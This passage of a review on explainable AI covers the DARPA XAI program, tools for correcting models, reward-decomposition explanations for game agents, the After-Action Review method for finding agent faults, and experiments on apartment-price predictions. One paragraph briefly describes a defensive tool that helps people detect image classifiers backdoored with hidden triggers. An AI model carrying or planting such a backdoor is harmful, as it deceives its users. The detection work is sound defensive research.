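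Correcting a system can also make people think less of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more interactive feedback judged the system more negatively in tasks with objectively correct answers, such as marking an object in an image. The paper contrasts these with subjective tasks, where feedback serves less to fix errors than to bring the system closer to the user's own view. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, since telling hockey from baseball is also an objective task and feedback raised trust there. All these results concern how people felt about a system, but EluciDebug's arrows at least let users check what a correction had done.

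### Correcting more complex models

A naive Bayes classifier has a separate number for each pair of word and topic, so a user can change it directly with a bar on the screen. A neural network has no such number, so a training procedure has to turn a user's correction into changes across the network. For example, a doctor might see that an X-ray classifier relies on an irrelevant part of the scan and mark that part for the classifier to ignore. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes several ways to make such corrections. Developers can retrain the model without the irrelevant input, add a penalty during training when the model's explanations conflict with the user's marks, or disable features inside the network. The paper also proposes testing whether the explanations were useful by comparing the model's accuracy before and after the corrections.

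The interface can still look much like EluciDebug's. *XMD* (2022) lets users correct a language-processing model by clicking on words, either in the explanation of a single example or in a ranked list for the whole task. But users may also want to give reasons that don't correspond to any of the model's inputs. *Talking Back* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who prefers one diagnostic explanation because of subtle interactions between a patient's history, symptoms and treatment. It suggests that large language models could accept such reasons as free text.

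People seem able to supply usable corrections, at least for simple images. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box around the area that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Earlier research had suggested that people rely too much on a system that does well at first, but the order in which participants saw good and bad boxes had only small effects, and their corrections were generally good. The classifier was fictitious, so the experiment could not test whether the corrections would improve a model.

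*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a program that lets users change a neural network by editing a decision tree. CoExplain trains the tree to imitate the network and shows it to the user. When the user edits the tree, CoExplain converts the new version into an equivalent network. It can then train that network further on data, and the user can set sliders to limit how far the result departs from the rules in the edited tree.

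Their study had 43 participants and three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five attributes. To create a disagreement, the researchers trained the original network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule drawn from another. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and a third could edit it with CoExplain's help.

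| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs predicted correctly, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model outputs predicted correctly, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model accuracy on the original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model accuracy on the guideline kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

(The first two rows are for participants with the explanation in view. The overall difference between groups in the last row was not statistically significant.)

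Editing made the model much easier to predict but less accurate on the data it was originally built for. CoExplain recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4. As with EluciDebug, correcting the model's reasons reduced the number of labels needed. In a simulation of the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues needed 148 labeled cases to match the edited models, and they estimated that a person would take about 16 minutes to label them.

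Chen and colleagues kept their models small for the user's sake, as Kulesza and colleagues did. The trees had at most four levels, and the networks had about 150 artificial neurons. Chen and colleagues argue that the method can handle larger networks, but that people would struggle to edit them. They suggest dividing a large model into parts that users could edit separately, but they have not tested this.

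The high prediction scores also need careful interpretation, because the groups were not predicting the same model. People who could edit were largely predicting the consequences of their own rules. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." This is real simulatability, but it may not help much with failure prediction. A user who wrongly believes that old houses are always cheap can write that into the model, which will then undervalue a sought-after historic house. She will predict the low price correctly and see nothing wrong with it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that editing can reinforce a user's mistakes, but they did not measure whether participants noticed when the model was wrong.

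## The DARPA program that specified a model and an interface

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) called for proposals to open a four-year research program. DARPA wanted learning systems with two named parts, an *explainable model* and an *explanation interface*, as well as separate work on the psychology of explanation. It attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Expert systems could show a trace of their reasoning, but they cost too much to build and coped badly with the real world. The machine learning models that replaced them worked better but were much harder to explain.

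The program was meant for people who depend on a system's output in their work. One of DARPA's examples is an intelligence analyst whose software picks items out of large collections of video and other data. She has to discard false alarms, and the software may become less accurate as the data changes. Another example is an operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions, perhaps under conditions its designers did not plan for.

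David Gunning, the program's first manager, briefed applicants the day after the call came out. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed six questions such a user would want to ask the system.

| The user's question | What an answer has to cover |
|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | The reasons for one decision |
| "Why not something else?" | The reasons against an alternative |
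| "When do you succeed?" | The kinds of case the system handles well |
| "When do you fail?" | The kinds of case it gets wrong |
| "When can I trust you?" | Whether to accept a particular output |
| "How do I correct an error?" | A way to change the system's behavior |

Earlier programs could answer some of these questions. MYCIN could explain why it had reached one conclusion and not another, and EluciDebug let users correct errors. The questions about success, failure and trust are harder because they concern the system's record over many cases, so a complete list of the reasons for one decision does not answer them.

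Gunning's 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrated the program's aim with a picture of a cat. An existing system would report "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The planned one would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would point out a distinctive feature in the picture. The user could then say, "I know when you'll fail." But dogs also have fur, whiskers and claws, so a system that mistook a dog for a cat could give the same three reasons, and the user would not learn of the mistake from them.

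### Separate parts, built together

DARPA treated the model and the interface as separate research challenges but required every development team to build both. It expected breakthroughs to come from "the right combination of machine learning and HCI" (human-computer interaction) and thought the two research communities needed to talk to each other more. Gunning told applicants that each team should have a lead researcher or group from each field. He expected 8 to 12 teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year.

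Some of DARPA's other aims favored keeping the model and interface separable. It encouraged interfaces that would work with as many kinds of model as possible, including existing ones. It also wanted the program's software to have a "plug-and-play" architecture, so that developers could add, remove or replace components. Joint development lets designers change what the module computes when they find out what users need. But if a team only tests its model and interface together, it can't tell which of them is responsible for any benefit.

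DARPA suggested three strategies for the explainable model, and left applicants free to combine them or propose something else:

- *Deep explanation* modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize, or trains a second network to put explanations into words. One of Gunning's slides has a sentence that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown. DARPA noted that a second network might produce explanations without identifying the features the original network used. A sentence like this can therefore describe the bird correctly and still be unfaithful to the classifier.
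- *Interpretable models* have a structure that people can follow, so the task model supplies its own explanation. DARPA's examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules learned from data.
- *Model induction* treats an existing model as a black box, observes how it responds to different inputs and infers a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. The result is a post hoc explanation.

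DARPA was less specific about the interface. It told designers to consider the user's task and her mental model of the system, and to think about visual displays, natural language and explanation by example or analogy. It also wanted a dialog in which she could ask for more detail. DARPA cited EluciDebug as a "basic" explanation interface because the model behind it was simple, and asked applicants to explain more complex systems.

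### How three teams paired the parts

Eleven teams started work in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes what each had built after about a year. David Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the program.

The team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies built a system that answers questions about pictures. Its explanation module uses individual neurons in a deep network, which the researchers match with concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons are active during a decision, the module can report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. The interface offers four kinds of explanation: a statement in plain language, a picture with the influential areas highlighted, similar cases from the training data, and reasons for rejecting other answers. The user can start from any of these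 and examine the evidence in more detail.

Several kinds of explanation can keep a fault in the module from misleading the user. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to round tables, the written explanation would mention wheels in a picture that has none, but the highlighted picture might show that the network was responding to a table.

The team at the University of Texas at Dallas chose interpretable models called *tractable probabilistic logic models*, a family that includes decision trees. "Tractable" means that a computer can work out the probabilities in a reasonable time. The system recognizes activities in video and text, for instance in recordings of people cooking. Its interface shows the model's structure and several related explanations, and lets the user correct the model or add background knowledge. If the system labeled a clip "peeling a carrot" when the cook was slicing it,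 a user might find that the model linked carrots too strongly with peeling, and correct that link. The reasons come from the model itself, as in EluciDebug, but the team still needed new algorithms to answer complex requests for explanations.

Rutgers University explained models by showing examples. Its method, Bayesian teaching, uses theories of how people learn to select the few examples from a data set that are most likely to lead a learner to the model's conclusion. In one of Gunning's slides, the system labels a face angry because it resembles one set of faces and differs from another. Gunning and Aha report that such examples helped people reason more accurately about a model's decisions on unfamiliar images and, with familiar images, helped them judge how far to trust the model.

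Matt Turek, who took over as program manager in 2019, describes a later version for doctors in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Rutgers and GE Healthcare used examples to explain a classifier for pneumothorax, which is air around a lung that can make it collapse. The radiologists in the study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This suggests good simulatability, but Turek gives no figures and no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples. To catch the algorithm's errors, the radiologists would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves, which was the harder task.

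Other teams divided the work differently. At Texas A&M, a deep network made the predictions and simpler models learned to mimic it and supplied the explanations. The Berkeley team distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which its system generated without considering the user, from "rational" ones, which it selected using a model of her beliefs. The text planner of the Explainable Expert Systems project had made a similar selection when it looked for goals that the user shared. (Oregon State, which built an interface for people who test game-playing agents, later ran some of the program's most detailed user studies.)

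### How DARPA planned to test them

DARPA planned to spend 18 months on demonstrations, with each team working on problems of its own choice. In the remaining 30 months, the teams were to compete on common problems set by the evaluator. One set would involve analyzing data, and the other would involve controlling a simulated autonomous system. Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the experiments:

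- the explainable system with its explanations switched off;
- the same system with full explanations;
- the same system with partial explanations, to test the value of particular features;
- a control, which was a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself.

In an invented example of these conditions, analysts classify 100 video clips. They get 80 right with the control system, 78 with the explainable system when its explanations are off, 81 with partial explanations and 84 with full ones. Switching to the explainable model lowers the number of right answers by two, and full explanations then raise it by six. Three of those six depend on what the partial explanations left out.

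The comparison still doesn't separate the module's contribution to the gain from the interface's, because switching off the explanations removes both. If the full explanations had added nothing, the evaluators would not know whether the module had computed nothing useful or the interface had presented useful output badly. A team could have designed its partial condition to change only the display, but the plan did not require this.

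The plan also specified what to measure.

| Category | What the evaluators would assess |
|---|---|
| Model performance | Accuracy compared with the best systems that don't explain themselves |
| Explanation goodness | Features of the explanation, judged against set criteria |
| Explanation satisfaction | The user's ratings of completeness, usefulness and accuracy |
| Mental model | How well the user understands the system and predicts its behavior in new situations |
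| Task performance | The user's success at the task the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the output and when not to |

DARPA's original list also included "correctability", or whether the user could identify and correct errors, but only as "extra credit". DARPA thought this would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

These categories distinguish liking an explanation from being able to use it, which many studies of explanations fail to do. The mental-model category includes simulatability, and the trust category is the closest to failure prediction. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition connected the categories in a diagram. In the diagram, an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model improves her performance, and appropriate trust gradually replaces her initial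 trust or mistrust. Each step is a hypothesis. For example, a user could understand the system better and still perform no better at her task.

### What had happened by 2021

The program ended in 2021. In a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, its managers and lead evaluator explained that they had dropped the planned common test problems because they came to think that exploring many approaches in many areas would be more valuable. This was reasonable for a program whose subjects ranged from drones to news articles, but a smaller comparison might have been possible. Teams from Berkeley, SRI International, Raytheon BBN and Rutgers had all demonstrated systems that answered questions about images. The evaluators could have given all four the same images and questions, and perhaps tried one team's interface with another team's model.

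The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict how well a given explanation would work. Designers could have used it to compare explanations before recruiting participants. This proved too ambitious, so the team produced descriptive models of the explanation process instead.

For the final year, the Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators, led by Eric Vorm, created an "explanation scoring system" that rated the design of user studies rather than the quality of the explanations. It covered the task, participants, explanations, interface, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score meant that a study was sound, even if it found that the explanation was useless.

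About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. According to Turek, researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants tested different systems on different tasks, so the total doesn't come from one large experiment.

Turek lists lessons from the studies, citing a 2019 report on the program's first phase. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.

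The lesson about wrong outputs is directly relevant to "When do you fail?", but it doesn't show that users could predict failures. People have more to gain from any kind of help when the AI is wrong, and an explanation might simply have made them slow down and look again. Determining whether users could predict failures would require the agreement and override rates for right and wrong outputs, which Turek's summary doesn't include.

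Two other projects come closer to giving users a way to deal with failures. A Carnegie Mellon tool helped people find "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. The tool generated altered images that gave clues to the trigger. The user could cut out a suspicious patch, add it to other images and see whether the classifier failed. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors. Turek does not compare this with a person working without the tool, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

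At Berkeley, letting users advise a self-driving system through written rules increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Researchers never applied users' feedback from the hockey and baseball experiments, but Turek reports that the Berkeley advice changed the car's behavior and made it safer, so the extra trust had some basis.

The program could not determine which kind of explanation module best distinguished right outputs from wrong ones, or which kind of interface made that distinction clearest to users. Each team had tested its own model with its own interface, usually on its own task. If radiologists do well with the Rutgers examples, that doesn't show whether the four modes of Raytheon BBN's interface would have helped them more. The retrospective concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and that measuring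 how effective explanations are still needed much more work.

### Did explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA had assumed an "inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability. Gunning illustrated this with a chart that plotted accuracy against explainability. Deep learning was at the accurate but unexplainable end, and decision trees were at the opposite end. The program aimed to make every type of model more explainable while keeping its accuracy high.

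Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off a myth. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart was not based on any data and that its axes had no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. (Gunning's slides did label the explainability axis "notional", so he wasn't presenting it as a measurement, but the program's strategy rested on the relationship it showed.)

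Rudin's main argument is that a chart like DARPA's treats the data as fixed, whereas in practice analysts look at their results, find problems in the data and try again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by using models they could interpret, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, was equally accurate.

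She objects just as strongly to the strategy that DARPA called model induction. If a simple model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches only 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Even a close match may produce the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation that used race could predict the model's outputs fairly well, but its explanations would cite race, which the original model did not use.

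Later work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin, although black boxes sometimes do slightly better. She and several colleagues argued in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, even when the data and the performance measure are fixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses an experiment on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which black-box models did slightly better. It also cites a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that outperformed other interpretable models on nearly every data set, though on one it did slightly worse than two standard methods that combine many decision trees.

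Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. The comparison did not include black boxes, so it can't settle the dispute, but it does show how much interpretable methods differ from one another. Two methods were consistently strong at predicting quantities: explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate learned effect for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no classification. Methods that explicitly optimized for simplicity took much longer to train, a drawback that DARPA's chart left out.

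All this evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income, whereas DARPA's teams worked mostly with images, video, text and simulated vehicles. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she maintains that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

By the end, the program's managers also had evidence against a simple trade-off between explainability and performance, reporting in their retrospective that explainability could sometimes improve performance. One reason they gave is that training a system to produce explanations as well as answers gives it extra guidance about what to learn. They cautioned that this might not hold in every case.

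Turek's example is Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique for distinguishing very similar things, such as variants of an aircraft. An explanation method finds the parts of the image that led to the network's first answer. Guided Zoom compares these parts with the evidence the network relied on in training, and may change the answer if they don't match.

| Images | Accuracy of the network alone | Accuracy with Guided Zoom |
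|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Guided Zoom removed about 15% of the errors on birds and 11% on dogs and aircraft. This suggests that the explanations contained some information about whether an answer was right, which is the first thing a user would need in order to anticipate a failure. Guided Zoom used that information itself, without an interface or a user. The result doesn't show that interpretable models can match deep learning on images, because the network was as hard to interpret as before.

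## Explaining a game-playing agent to people who must judge it

The Oregon State University team in the DARPA program wanted to help people decide when an AI agent should act for them. It used strategy games to study this, in which a player manages forces and chooses targets. The team mostly recruited people who knew such games but had no training in AI.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many such agents learn to estimate the total future reward each action will bring, then choose the action with the highest estimate.

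### Splitting the reward into parts

A single total gives a user no idea why the agent prefers one move to another. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, addressed this with *reward decomposition*. The designers sort the rewards into named types, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type:

value of a move = sum of its estimated future rewards of each type

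Suppose an agent can attack either a fort or a tank, and its designers have named three types of reward.

| Type of reward (invented figures) | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies | +100 | +60 |
| Damage to friends | −40 | −5 |
| Damage to towns | −10 | −15 |
| Total | +50 | +40 |

The agent attacks the fort. The extra 40 points for damage to enemies and the 5 points saved on towns outweigh the extra 35 points lost through damage to friends. An interface can show each number as a bar, so a user can see this trade-off and may object to it. She may also notice a number that looks wrong, such as points lost through damage to friends when there are no friends near the fort.

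SHAP also divides a number into parts, but only after the model has made its prediction. Here the agent chooses by adding up the parts, so the bars accurately show that last step. They don't show where each part came from. In Anderson and colleagues' agent, a separate neural network estimated each type of reward, and the −40 would be as hard to trace as any other network's output.

The researchers used saliency maps to fill some of this gap. Their program altered one property of an object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30%, and measured how much each estimate changed. The more an estimate changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

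The researchers described these maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which invites people to read too much into them. A bright tank shows only that changing the tank would change the estimate. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested claims people had drawn from saliency maps of agents playing Atari games. They found that the claims were often subjective and impossible to disprove, and concluded that the maps were better for exploring an agent's behavior than explaining it. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use them mainly for exploration.

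### Four configurations and no clear winner

Anderson and colleagues compared the effects of showing saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither in an experiment with 124 students who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple game in which the agent controls a tank at the center of a map and must attack one of four quadrants each turn. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it damages towns or if it or its friends are damaged.

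All participants watched the same 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted what the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw the agent's move and whatever explanation their group received, so an explanation could improve only their later predictions. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent made its decisions.

The researchers scored these descriptions on whether they included four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score, and made small adjustments for additional insights and errors. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither. Seeing only one kind did not significantly improve scores.

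The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was maximizing its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The reward bars also revealed a fault that the researchers call "paranoia". During training, the agent sometimes moved at random and hit its own side. Its estimates therefore included penalties for hitting its own side in the future, even though the random moves stopped after training. Only eight participants pointed this out, all of them among those who had seen the bars, and they made up about one in eight of that group. The module had computed the evidence of a fault and the interface had displayed it, but most users did not infer the fault from it.

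The predictions showed no such advantage for any group. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice.

- At the tenth and twelfth decisions, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group did better than random guessing. Everyone in the group with only reward bars got the tenth decision wrong. The agent's own health was the key to that move, and the saliency maps could have shown its importance.
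- At the fourth decision, 77% of participants were wrong. They expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened a friend, but it attacked a different enemy. Most of those who got it right had seen reward bars.
- At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate, and people who saw none were the most accurate.

The last result suggests that the full display overwhelmed people, as Kulesza and colleagues had warned. At every decision, showing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Participants who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the participants without explanations predicted the move correctly, so an explanation could add little.

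The best of these displays therefore depends on the decision and on whether the designer wants users to describe the agent or predict its moves. The experiment did not test whether participants could recognize a bad move.

### An agent that predicts what will happen

The lack of a clear winner led Dodge, Anderson and colleagues to suggest, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, that people may struggle to form a coherent mental model of an agent that has no coherent model itself. The agent in the four-quadrant game was *model-free*, meaning it estimated the value of each move but did not predict the situations that would follow. It could not tell a user, for example, where the forces would stand after an attack on the fort. On this view, the problem lies in the task model, so a better interface cannot fix it.

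The team then built a *model-based* agent, which learns to predict how the game will change and uses those predictions to plan. It plays Tug of War, a game the team made with the StarCraft II engine. Each of the two players defends two bases, one in each lane. Every 30 seconds they can buy buildings that produce troops, which march and fight automatically. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all the bases survive for 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

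Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent chooses a move:

1. One neural network ranks the possible moves. The agent keeps its own 20 best and the opponent's 10 best, which makes 200 pairs.
2. Another network predicts the state of the game after each pair.
3. The agent repeats the process from each predicted state with five of its own moves and three of the opponent's. This produces 3,000 possible futures, each one minute ahead.
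4. The agent estimates its chance of winning in each future.
5. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, and picks the move that does best under that assumption.

The resulting tree of moves and predicted states is a complete record of the search, much like MYCIN's history tree. It is far too large to show at once, so the interface starts with the line of play the agent rates highest and lets the user open others. The neural networks that make the predictions are opaque, but their predictions are about troops and bases, which a person can check against the rules of the game even if the agent plays better than she does.

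Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours trying this on 13 games the agent had lost. They concentrated on decisions just before the estimated chance of winning fell sharply. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, although damage in this game is permanent. In another, it predicted that the opponent would have two immortals without any building to produce them. The session shows that the tree can reveal faults to people who know the system well, but there was no comparison group to measure how much the tree helped.

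The team also tested the tree on 22 students without AI expertise. Half saw the predicted futures, while the other half saw only the available moves and their estimated values. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues counted how many of the participants' remarks about the agent's reasoning drew on the explanation.

| Remarks that drew on the explanation | Moves and values only | Tree with predicted futures |
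|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of faults or confusion | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |
| Participants who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The team called this a comparison of model-free and model-based explanations, but both groups watched the same model-based agent. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that they simulated the model-free version by hiding the lower levels of the tree. Both groups therefore saw identical moves, which would have been very difficult to arrange with two separately trained agents. However, the experiment varied how much of the explanation people saw, not whether the agent had a coherent model, and people who see more have more to talk about.

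The change to the task model made the richer display possible, because a model-free agent could not have filled in the hidden levels. The change also let users check a predicted state against the next round of the game. One participant reported, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." A mismatch is not always a fault, because each prediction assumes a particular move by the opponent.

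### After-Action Review for AI

While watching people use the tree, the researchers realized that participants had to work out how the agent reasoned and also invent a method for investigating it, so the team decided to supply the method.

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to improve. The Oregon State version, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), takes one person through a similar sequence:

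1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the assessment.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision or a short run of decisions, the assessor says what she thinks should happen.
4. She watches, then describes what actually happened.
5. She says why she thinks it happened, and examines the agent's explanation.
6. She says what she would change about the agent's decisions and, in the original version, whether she would let it make them for her.
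7. After repeating steps 3 to 6, she reviews what she has learned overall.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the method with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. All participants watched the same agent lose the same game of Tug of War and used the same tree to look for problems at two decisions. The researchers chose these decisions because they contained ten known faults. The faults occurred naturally in the agent, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too small to notice easily.

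Five of the ten errors were impossible predictions about the game, such as two new immortals from a building that can produce only one per round. The others were faulty estimates of who would win. In one case, the agent gave itself a better than 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine building and a 0.1% chance if it bought two. Participants could find this suspicious without understanding neural networks.

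Both groups predicted the agent's move and then described what it had done. The AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent had done it and what they would change. They had to finish examining one row of the tree before starting another, and for each problem they found, they answered a similar set of questions and could add a label. The other group could move around the tree as they liked.

| Average result | AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
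|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified one of the faults (precision) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision only narrowly. More people in the AAR/AI group found each of the ten faults. Measured by recall, these participants found about three times as many faults. Khanna and colleagues say they were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

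The experiment gives unusually clear evidence about an explanation interface because both groups had the same agent, module and tree, and only the guidance differed. It doesn't show which part of the guidance helped. The team had hoped that making a prediction in advance would encourage people to question the agent, but both groups made predictions. The useful part may have been the extra questions, the labels or the requirement to finish each row.

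The average AAR/AI participant still missed most faults, finding the equivalent of about 2.3 out of 10, and more than four in five of the group's reports did not match a known fault. The team nevertheless describes the result as "high recall" in its summary of its studies. The task was also easier than ordinary supervision in one respect, because the researchers had told everyone that the agent would lose and that they should look for problems. Someone who relies on an agent at work may not know that it has faults. The study did not test whether people who found more faults made better decisions about when to let the agent play.

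Oregon State University reports that the results persuaded DARPA to fund the team for another year. Researchers have since combined the review with a language model. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that shows synchronized video of a mission from the human's and the agent's points of view. Users can ask about the agent's decisions through a chatbot, which answers from a log of events and a document describing how each agent works.

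### Loss in Value

Many studies test a user's mental model by asking her to predict the agent's next move, and count each answer as right or wrong. This treats a near miss and a wild guess the same. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, propose several ways to give partial credit. One of them is *Loss in Value*, which uses the agent's own estimates:

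Loss in Value = agent's estimate for the move it chose − agent's estimate for the move the user predicted

At the first decision in the four-quadrant game, the agent estimated the four possible attacks at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points and chose the one with the highest estimate.

| User's prediction | Agent's estimate | Right or wrong | Loss in Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | 31 | Right | 0 |
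| Its second choice | −28 | Wrong | 59 |
| Its third choice | −284 | Wrong | 315 |
| Its last choice | −313 | Wrong | 344 |

A user who predicts the second choice has recognized that the agent rates two of the attacks as disastrous. A user who predicts the last choice has missed this, and her loss is almost six times as large.

A low loss doesn't prove that a user understands the agent. If the agent's estimates for all its moves are nearly equal, even a random guess will score well. Two moves can also have similar totals for different reasons. Because the agent's estimates are the standard, a user who expects the agent to make a better move than it does will lose points. The score therefore measures simulatability, not failure prediction.

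Koujalgi and colleagues used the measure to reanalyze the predictions from the four-configuration experiment. They still found no significant difference between saliency maps, reward bars, both and neither, so crude scoring probably did not cause the earlier result. They also ran a new experiment with 86 people and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which the agent chose among 36 squares. When they scored answers as right or wrong, they found no significant differences between the eight groups. When they gave partial credit based on the agent's ranking of the squares, they found one significant difference, at a single move, where a group with two explanations did worse than the others.

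Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, found the measure more informative in a similar game. Their 69 participants each made 17 predictions over three games. One group of 34 used the original explanations, and 35 people used a version that the designers had revised with GenderMag, a method for making software work for people with different ways of solving problems. (In a later field study, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues developed a variant of GenderMag for AI products.)

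Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the two versions on only one of the 17 predictions, while Loss in Value showed a difference on six. Loss in Value also showed that women predicted the agent's moves significantly better than men with both versions, which the cruder score did not show. The researchers saw the six differences on a chart, so they are better treated as possible differences to investigate than as separate findings.

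The participants' comments suggested that a new display in the revised version, "Top 5 Moves", was the likely cause. It listed the five squares the agent had rated highest at its previous turn, and more than a third of the people who had it said it was useful. On three of the six predictions, the game was still following the same course, and one of the listed squares was usually a good guess. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list obsolete, so even an accurate record of the agent's previous ratings could mislead people about its next move. People with the display still chose from the list significantly more often than people who had never seen it. The researchers call this overreliance, although people relied too heavily on an explanation rather than on the agent's decision.

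## Whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions of prices and diagnoses

Experiments on apartment prices and hospital diagnoses resemble everyday work more closely than the search for faults in Tug of War did. People judged cases themselves while able to see a model's prediction, and some predictions were badly wrong.

### Apartment prices, with and without the calculation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on apartment prices in New York City, with 3,800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their task model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only two features:

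predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. For the other four, the researchers separately varied the number of features the model used (two or eight) and whether participants saw the calculation or only its result. The calculation served as its own explanation, as a decision tree does. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored. After rounding, both versions of the model gave the same price for every apartment but one, so any difference in people's answers came from how the model appeared on the screen.

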